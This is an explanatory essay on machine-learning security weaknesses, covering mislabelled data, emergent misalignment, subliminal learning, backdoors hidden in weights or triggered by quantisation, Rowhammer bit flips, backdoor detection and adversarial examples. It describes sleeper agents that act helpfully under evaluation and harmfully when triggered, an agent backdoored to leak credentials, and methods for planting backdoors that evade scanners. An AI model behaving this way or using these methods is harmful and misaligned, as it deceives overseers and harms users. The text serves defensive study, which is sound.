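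In a document sorter this is mainly a quality problem, but it becomes a security problem when someone who wants a particular answer controls the feature. If most of the email company's benign messages happened to end with the same legal disclaimer, a flexible filter might treat the disclaimer as a sign of harmless mail. An attacker could then copy the disclaimer into a malicious message to help it get past the filter.

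In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that the neural network in the antivirus product Cylance PROTECT was biased in favour of a popular video game. When they appended text from the game's main program to malicious files, the product classified most of them as benign, so an attacker didn't have to rewrite any malware. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% of the files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, but CERT/CC expected that attackers would still be able to evade detection by manipulating those that remained.

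SC Media traced the bias to a choice by Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to stop false alarms. But nobody had meant to let malware through, and the model relied on the game's text before any attacker used it. CERT/CC called this over-reliance on specific details "an instance of a common weakness in machine learning algorithms". In *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023), AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, instead classifies the case by the attack, as an adversarial example.

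Language models learn shortcuts from the form of sentences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models link certain sentence structures to certain topics, so a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may answer "France", as if asked where Paris is. They also showed that these links can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports a related failure in 16 models, whose refusals depended partly on how a request was phrased. The researchers traced this to a lack of variety in the safety training data, and adding variety made the models considerably more robust.

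### Effects far from the data

In all these cases, the damage is closely related to the fault in the data. For example, a filter trained on mislabelled invoices lets invoices through. Two results from 2025 suggest that this isn't always true of language models.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model learns from the implied intention, since an assistant that puts security holes in someone's program without telling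 them is behaving badly towards that person. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions used to measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning.

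In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), other models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data also gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can determine whether the behaviour appears, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that its strength depends on how far a prompt is from the training data in the model's internal representation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had increased. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, so the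 prompts alone can't explain the misalignment.

For a company that trains a programming assistant on its own old code, the most relevant experiment is probably the one in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. The models looked fine in standard tests, but they gave misaligned answers when the instructions at the start of a conversation concerned coding. They did this more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. The insecure code was selected for its security holes, so it's unclear how much effect the scattered mistakes in an ordinary collection would have.

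The second result concerns data with no visible fault. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now tended to choose cats. This effect is called subliminal learning, and Clarke and colleagues later used it for their German-speaking backdoor. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model.

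Researchers still dispute how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. With a correction of suitable size, a student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. Without the standard opening instructions used in its training, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

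*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports subliminal learning in a small model, with 160 million parameters, when all of them were trained. It also reports much weaker transfer between models that had different random starting parameters and saw their training text in a different order. Among the students that exceeded every control, the preference typically increased by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by less than one point when they differed in both starting parameters and data order. In the small model, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

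Developers often train models on text written by other models, which could spread an unwanted trait without anyone intending it. If the examples contain only numbers, a reviewer who reads them one by one would not see the trait. Knowing which model produced the examples would be more useful than reading them.

### Quality defect or security weakness

Once the employee has mislabelled the invoice family, the filter has a quality defect. By MITRE's definition it probably also has a security weakness, even before anybody sends such an invoice, because a weakness need not be exploitable. The heading of MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends* describes CWE as a list of weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities". A classification of attacks, like that of Vassilev and colleagues, does not cover the defect until there is an adversary.

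The Cylance case supports the wider reading. The product was just as easy to fool before the researchers examined it, and a developer who doesn't call the condition a weakness until there is an attack loses the chance to remove it beforehand.

The case for classifying wrong training data as a weakness is stronger for the practices that produce dangerous errors than for individual errors or an error rate. Such practices include taking all labels from one source without an independent check, or letting a feature that senders control count as proof of harmlessness. They differ from product to product, and a reviewer can find them in advance. Every trained model makes errors, however, and probably every large dataset has wrong labels. If each of them counted, every product would have the weakness, and listing it would help nobody. Individual errors are also hard to review. A reviewer can recognise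 an unsafe SQL command without knowing who will attack it, but nobody can tell which of 40,000 wrong labels in a dataset matters until someone works out which inputs it lets through.

CWE already includes problems only loosely connected to security. MITRE maintains a selection of entries for quality issues that "only indirectly make it easier to introduce a vulnerability" or make one harder to detect or mitigate. One entry from January 2019, reproduced on the website CVE Find (2019), lists reduced maintainability as its consequence. MITRE calls it "primarily a quality issue with no direct security implications" and advises anyone explaining a real vulnerability to look for a more direct cause.

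Wrong labels in a test set fit that description well, because they make a vulnerability harder to detect. Concentrated errors in training data are a more direct cause of vulnerabilities. Code that is hard to maintain does harm only after a programmer makes another mistake in it, whereas the next training run is enough to turn the mislabelled invoices into a rule that lets malware through.

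## Weaknesses stored in a model's parameters

Anyone who can write to the email filter's parameter file can raise the threshold from 5 to 9, for instance by changing the mean for malicious mail from 8 to 16. Most malicious mail then gets through. This is model poisoning, which covers changing a trained model's parameters and supplying a pre-trained component whose parameters have been altered. Vassilev and colleagues list it separately from data poisoning.

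The company would notice such a crude change the first time it tested the filter. A file of numbers is more dangerous if the model passes its tests but someone knows how to make it fail, perhaps by putting a certain word in a message or by relying on what users do to the file after they download it.

### Code inside a model file

Some model files contain code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to any function on the machine. Loading a pickle file from an untrusted source may therefore run malicious code before the model processes any input.

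This is an ordinary software weakness, CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", where deserialising means turning a stored file back into objects in memory. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of CWE entries, places it among the general software weaknesses that appear in AI products. None of the four weaknesses it lists as specific to AI describes altered weights. One, CWE-1434, mentions "inference parameters", but these are settings a developer chooses for running a model, such as how randomly it picks words.

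Malicious code in a model file differs from a backdoor in the weights in that copying only the weights into a new file removes the code but keeps the backdoor. A scanner that searches model files for dangerous commands can't find such a backdoor, because the backdoor contains no commands.

### Backdoors in the weights

A filter with two parameters is too simple to contain a backdoor. Suppose the company replaces it with one that has a weight for every word in a large dictionary. The program adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above 5. The supplier of the trained weights has given one meaningless word, "zorvex", a weight of −100. Ordinary messages never contain this word, so the weight doesn't affect the filter's results when it is tested on them, but almost any message that includes "zorvex" gets through.

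Anyone who read down the list would spot the −100, but in a neural network the effect of a word depends on many parameters in successive layers, none of which has to look unusual. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. To create such a backdoor, Khilar put a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question in some training examples and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished models agreed with nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase was present, and answered about 88% of questions correctly when it was absent.

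This is a form of data poisoning, except that the victim receives only the weights and can't inspect the training data. The changes can also be tiny. Khilar cites an attack that alters only the numbers representing the trigger's tokens, about 0.00002% of Llama-3-8B's parameters, and succeeds at least 93% of the time.

A backdoor can also make a model take harmful actions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that can operate other software, whose weights make it send login credentials to an attacker if the system date is in 2026. Its reply to the user is the same either way, so a tester who reads only the replies will miss the theft. Hubinger and colleagues had already used a date as a trigger in 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes their "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully in evaluations but turned harmful when the prompt gave a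 certain year. This behaviour persisted through safety training.

### Behaviour that appears after rounding

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes if each parameter is a 32-bit number, and 7 gigabytes at 8 bits. People who run models on their own computers therefore often round the parameters, which is called quantisation. Rounding can turn a very small difference into a large one. For example, 0.49 and 0.51 round to 0 and 1.

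Suppose the filter's supplier gives 20 words that are typical of malicious mail a weight of 0.49 each. A message with all 20 scores 9.8, and the filter blocks it. If the company then rounds all weights to whole numbers, the same message scores 0 and gets through. With weights of 0.51, the filter would have behaved almost identically before rounding, but the message would have scored 20 afterwards. The company therefore can't tell from tests of the unrounded filter whether rounding will let such messages through.

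Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that this works on language models. Common quantisation methods scale the weights in each block and round each one to the nearest of a few permitted values, so every weight within a given interval rounds to the same value. The researchers trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour away while keeping every weight within its interval. The model behaves well until a user quantises it, which restores the misbehaviour.

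They tested three kinds of misbehaviour: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and advertising McDonald's. An automatic analyser checked the code written for test cases that covered four kinds of vulnerability. The table gives some results for 8-bit rounding.

| Model and behaviour | Original model | Altered model before rounding | Altered model after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
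| Phi-2, secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-2b, refusals | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-2b, mentions of McDonald's | 0% | 0.13% | 74.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, mentions of McDonald's | 0.07% | 0.27% | 72.3% |

Before rounding, the altered StarCoder-3b and Phi-2 wrote more secure code than the originals, which might attract careful users. The developer's safety training did not protect Phi-3-mini. The models' general abilities changed little, so ordinary benchmark scores would not have raised suspicion even after rounding.

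These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the attack covered only simple rounding methods that users can apply without extra data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to the popular GGUF formats, where rounded values are chosen to minimise the overall error, and reports success with nine data types on three models. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) points out that the attacker has no control over the model after uploading it, and it is the user who completes the attack by rounding.

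Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding pushes many of them out of their intervals. In Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after rounding from 18.5% to 97.5% and hardly affected programming ability. With a tenth of that noise, the share reached only 32.6%, and with ten times as much, the model could barely program. Egashira and colleagues warn that nobody has studied the noise's side effects beyond benchmarks. They also recommend testing the rounded model, since people will use that version. Testers can easily notice an unwanted advertisement, but they will find insecure code only if they check for it.

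### Flipped bits

A model's file can be intact on disk while its weights are wrong in memory. A computer stores a 32-bit number as a sign bit $s$, eight bits for an exponent $e$, and 23 bits for a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1. Apart from some special cases, its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f).$$

For 0.5, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006. In the 16-bit format that many models use, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. A weight that large can dominate the sum it contributes to.

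An attacker can flip bits without permission to write to them. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The paper assumes that the attacker and victim share the GPU, as some cloud set-ups allow, and that the GPU's error correction is off.

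The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, and used four of them against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They tried each bit 50 times, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the four bits hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and each reduced every classifier's accuracy to almost zero. One took ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the eight could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and the researchers found no flips on two other GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

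NVIDIA recommends switching on error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit in each small group of bytes. Lin and colleagues found that this slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past this defence by accessing the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows that keep the memory's built-in protection busy. With error correction off, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. At such rates, two or three flips sometimes land in the same group, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, the attack still crashed an A6000 about once an hour. The paper also showed that an unprivileged user could take control of the machine, which would let them overwrite any weights it holds.

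The main fault here is in the memory chips, and CWE covers hardware weaknesses too. A digital signature on the model file doesn't detect the bit flip, because the flip happens after the file is loaded. The model's developer could still limit the damage with a program that regularly recalculates a checksum of the weights or rejects any weight far outside the usual range. Either check would catch a 0.5 that has become 32,768.

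### Flaws inherited from a base model

Few companies can afford to pretrain a large model, so most start from a published one and fine-tune it. In the word filter, a planted weight can survive fine-tuning. If none of the company's messages contains "zorvex", changing that word's weight changes no score, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is zero. The weight stays at −100 however long the company trains, and the same is true for every other customer who fine-tunes the filter.

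A neural network uses the same parameters for different inputs, so training on unrelated text can disturb a backdoor. Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model switch to German, and it weakened slowly under clean training, whereas the backdoors in the 2024 sleeper agents persisted. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning image classifiers reduced a backdoor's success much more in some set-ups than in others. Developers therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model removes any backdoor it has.

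Gaperon-8B is a published base model with a harmless backdoor that its developers openly added during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this backdoor, in which a trigger of nine Latin tokens switches the model's output from English to French. Anyone who fine-tunes Gaperon-8B starts with a model that already has the backdoor.

An inherited flaw can also be accidental. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They found that models often develop "natural trojans" from shortcuts in their training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these like planted triggers. They also consider it impractical for any single organisation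 to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. A flaw in a popular base model could therefore reach many products whose makers did nothing wrong, which makes it hard to say who should be held responsible.

### Finding and removing backdoors

The teams in the TrojAI programme searched for backdoors in two main ways. In weight analysis, they looked for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but it became much less effective on large models. In trigger inversion, they worked backwards from a model to find an input that makes it misbehave. This needed far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. They still regard detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem,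 because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, an output that varies. It may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

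Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The paper's method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn the trigger's theme but would still have to guess its exact form. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested. Such backdoors are easier to find by chance, but blocking one phrase won't disable them.

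Khilar tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from the weights alone. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:".

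Khilar then took the attacker's role and penalised this measurement during training. The method no longer found any trigger, although the backdoors worked every time and the models' normal accuracy did not drop. The main experiments also used models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so it's uncertain how well the method would work on larger ones, even against an attacker unaware of it.

A defender who finds a trace of a backdoor in the weights can't tell from it which weights to repair. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem, since some of the backdoor may remain after any attempt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites somewhat more encouraging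 results. A specialised form of adversarial training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, and simple monitors of a model's internal activity were very accurate, in controlled tests, at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The monitors don't require knowledge of the trigger either, but they have to run whenever the model is in use.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

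Attackers can study all these detectors and try to evade them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a detector could ever be good enough to prevent this. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. They proved two main theorems about whether the bank can discover this backdoor.

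One theorem concerns a bank that can submit applications to the model and see the answers but can't read its weights. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. The dishonest company adds a digital signature checker to the model. The checker treats some details of each application as a message and others as its signature, and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one application on which the altered and original models disagree. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The method works for any classifier, but a bank that could read the weights might notice the signature checker.

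The other theorem allows the bank to inspect all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of model, which decides by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the application as a list of numbers, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of its entries with those of another list, $g_i$. The trainer draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Because

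$$\cos\big(2\pi(t + \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = -\cos(2\pi t),$$

adding $k$ to an application reverses the sign of practically every term, and with it the decision.

To detect this, the bank would have to distinguish the rigged $g_i$ from honestly sampled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient algorithm for doing so would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm that the bank prescribed, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

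The theorem depends on that belief about lattices, and it covers only networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random features. It leaves open whether such a backdoor can survive the gradient descent that developers use to train deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues did prove that the signature backdoor can survive it, because any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent never changes it. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune a model rebuilt entirely this way would presumably notice that it learned nothing.

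Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to the lattice construction. Although the backdoor is hidden, its owner gains little from it, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does.

Researchers have since extended the theory towards models that people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow in practice. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by adding random noise to some of the weights and hiding a faint pattern in the noise. If a well-studied statistical problem is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the same classifier with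 noise alone. The backdoor succeeded in more than 93% of cases on a standard image dataset, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The method reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer might notice a drop at the upper end of that range. Someone who has the original file can also see that the weights have changed, but not whether the change includes a backdoor.

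All of these constructions need an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that someone who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data can't get the same protection. If ordinary training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the attacker's triggers, a defender with as many examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success either rose together or both stayed at chance.

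The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part, and Kaneko's proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. But it gives a principled reason for separating weaknesses in data from weaknesses in parameters. A stranger who plants web pages may cause the same misbehaviour as a supplier who hands over finished weights, but only the supplier can protect it with cryptography.

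### Listing a weakness that nobody can detect

CWE usually describes weaknesses at its "base" level, which MITRE defines as specific enough to provide methods for detection and prevention. It would be hard to write an entry for "a model with a backdoor in its weights" that meets this standard. Scanners can find some of these backdoors, but if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, others can't be found by any efficient scanner.

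Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer of such a network can secretly obtain a list of numbers that, added to any input, leaves the output almost unchanged, so two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish this network from one trained honestly, because the honestly trained network has such lists too. The dishonest trainer knows one, but nobody else can compute one in a reasonable time. Inspecting the file therefore can't reliably show whether the trainer was dishonest, because that depends on how they drew the random numbers and what they kept.

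It would be more useful to describe the weakness in terms of how the product was developed, as reliance on parameters from a party whose training nobody has checked. A reviewer can establish this by asking where the weights came from. To prevent it, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them as agreed. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they help less when the customer also depends on the supplier to design the model.

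Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. A customer can add random noise to each input several times and average the answers, which neutralises a backdoor if the noise is large compared with the change the attacker makes. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a bigger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses regularities in the correct answers instead. For example, if the correct answer $f$ is a linear function of the input, then $f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. The customer can pick a random $r$ and run the model on $x + r$ and $r$, so the trigger in $x$ never reaches the model intact. This requires knowing something about the correct answers in advance, but the email company trained its filter because it had no formula for malicious mail.

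An entry about unchecked parameters would apply to a great many products, since so many use models that other people trained. It would still distinguish a company that downloads weights from an anonymous account from one that knows who trained its model and how. Even when no inspection could have revealed a particular backdoor, proving that it exists is easy once someone has an input that triggers it, because anyone can run the model with and without the trigger and compare the answers.

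## Inputs built to make a model fail

Someone who sends malicious mail usually can't change a filter's training data or its parameter file, but always chooses what to send. Suppose the company's latest filter measures 1,000 features of each message, such as the share of capital letters, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each feature by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and blocks the message if the total is above 5.

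One malicious message scores 5.8, so the filter blocks it with a margin of 0.8. The sender rewrites it so that every feature with a positive weight falls by 0.02 and every feature with a negative weight rises by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1.0.$$

The message now scores 4.8 and reaches the inbox, although no feature has moved by more than a fiftieth of its range.

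The rewritten message is an adversarial input, one constructed to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the best-studied kind, the adversarial example, the attacker starts from an input $x$ that the model handles correctly and adds a small change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it, 0.02 in the example. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Because of the limit, $y$ is still the correct label for the altered input. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the rewritten message is still malicious. The CWE entry for failing to handle such changes is CWE-1039.

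Random changes of the same size would hardly matter. If the sender randomly moved each feature up or down by 0.02, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03. A company could therefore test its filter on thousands of slightly varied messages and never see the problem. With real mail, the sender has less freedom than this calculation assumes, because rewording a sentence changes several features at once, and not always in the desired direction.

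### Finding the right change

The sender has to know which way to move each feature. Anyone who has the filter's weights can read this off from their signs. In a neural network the effect of a feature depends on the rest of the input, but the attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each feature changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed taking a single step of full size in that direction:

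$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

This is the best possible attack on a filter that only adds up weighted features. It also worked on networks. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A leading network mislabeled a photograph after a much smaller change to each pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Later methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

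An attacker without the weights can learn from the model's answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its final output. If the email filter showed its scores, the sender could raise one feature at a time and see whether the score rose. This would reveal the sign of every weight in about 1,000 tests. If the filter shows only whether a message arrived, the sender can start from a blocked message that scores barely above 5. Lowering a feature then gets the message delivered only if that feature's weight is positive.

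The sender may not need to test the company's filter. They could instead train their own filter on similar mail. Suppose 80% of its weights have the same sign as the company's. If the sender moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers their own filter's score, 800 changes lower the company's score and 200 raise it, for a net reduction of 0.6. That is too small to overcome a margin of 0.8, but changes of 0.03 reduce the score by 0.9, which is enough.

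Models with different designs, or trained on different parts of a dataset, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Researchers call this transfer, and they had observed it in neural networks by 2014. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore a limited defence, and one input may defeat several companies' products. CERT/CC has published a note about classifiers trained by gradient descent as a group, rather than a particular product.

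### Why small changes work

Researchers disagree about why models are so sensitive. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to the design of the models. Developers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easy to train. In a linear model, the shift in the score is the number of features times their average weight times $\varepsilon$. The shift therefore grows with the number of features even if each change remains tiny, and an image has many thousands of pixels. This would also explain transfer, since models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights.

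*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested an assumption behind this explanation. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If near-linearity were the cause, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. The output also changed slope more often along the path of the attack than along a random path. This rules out the literal version of the explanation. But a function can change slope many times and still rise fairly steadily, so many small effects adding up may still be part of the answer.

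Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data and the aim of training. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated when an attacker makes the worst permitted change. Suppose malicious senders tend to put two spaces after a full stop. Let $y$ be 1 for malicious mail and −1 for benign mail, and let $f$ be 1 for messages with double spaces and −1 for the others. If $f$ matches $y$ in 80% of messages, then

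$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6,$$

so the feature is useful. Someone who can add or remove spaces freely can make it wrong every time, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] = -1.$$

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it discourages a model from using this feature. The fragile features in this theory predict the labels of new, unaltered data and fail only when someone attacks them, unlike the tobacco codes that misled document sorters, which were useless on documents from other sources.

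To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary photographs imperceptibly until a standard model misclassified each one, then labelled it with the model's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. A new model trained on it still classified unaltered test photographs well, which means the imperceptible changes must have contained real information about what cats look like in photographs. In another experiment, they altered the training images to keep only the features used by a model already hardened against attack. Ordinary training on these images produced a model that resisted attacks much better than usual.

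These results also explain transfer, because models trained on similar data will learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't cover every case. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful, so some seem to be mere bugs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, accepts that the features are predictive but leaves open whether they are artefacts or real properties of the objects. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most images, so the features may not be wholly foreign to human vision.

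A newer explanation is that these inputs exploit how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few of them occur at once, but their directions then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little to produce a large false signal in the one that matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on toy networks of that size. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. Nobody can directly adjust superposition in real networks, so for the image classifier ResNet18 they could show only that versions trained to resist attacks appeared to have less of it,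 using an indirect measure.

Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the last two explanations. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones representing fragile features. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tested, while ordinarily trained networks kept all 70 at two of the four settings. The weak signals were easy to overwhelm because they were only a thirtieth as strong as the others, and training may not remove fragile features in real images so cleanly.

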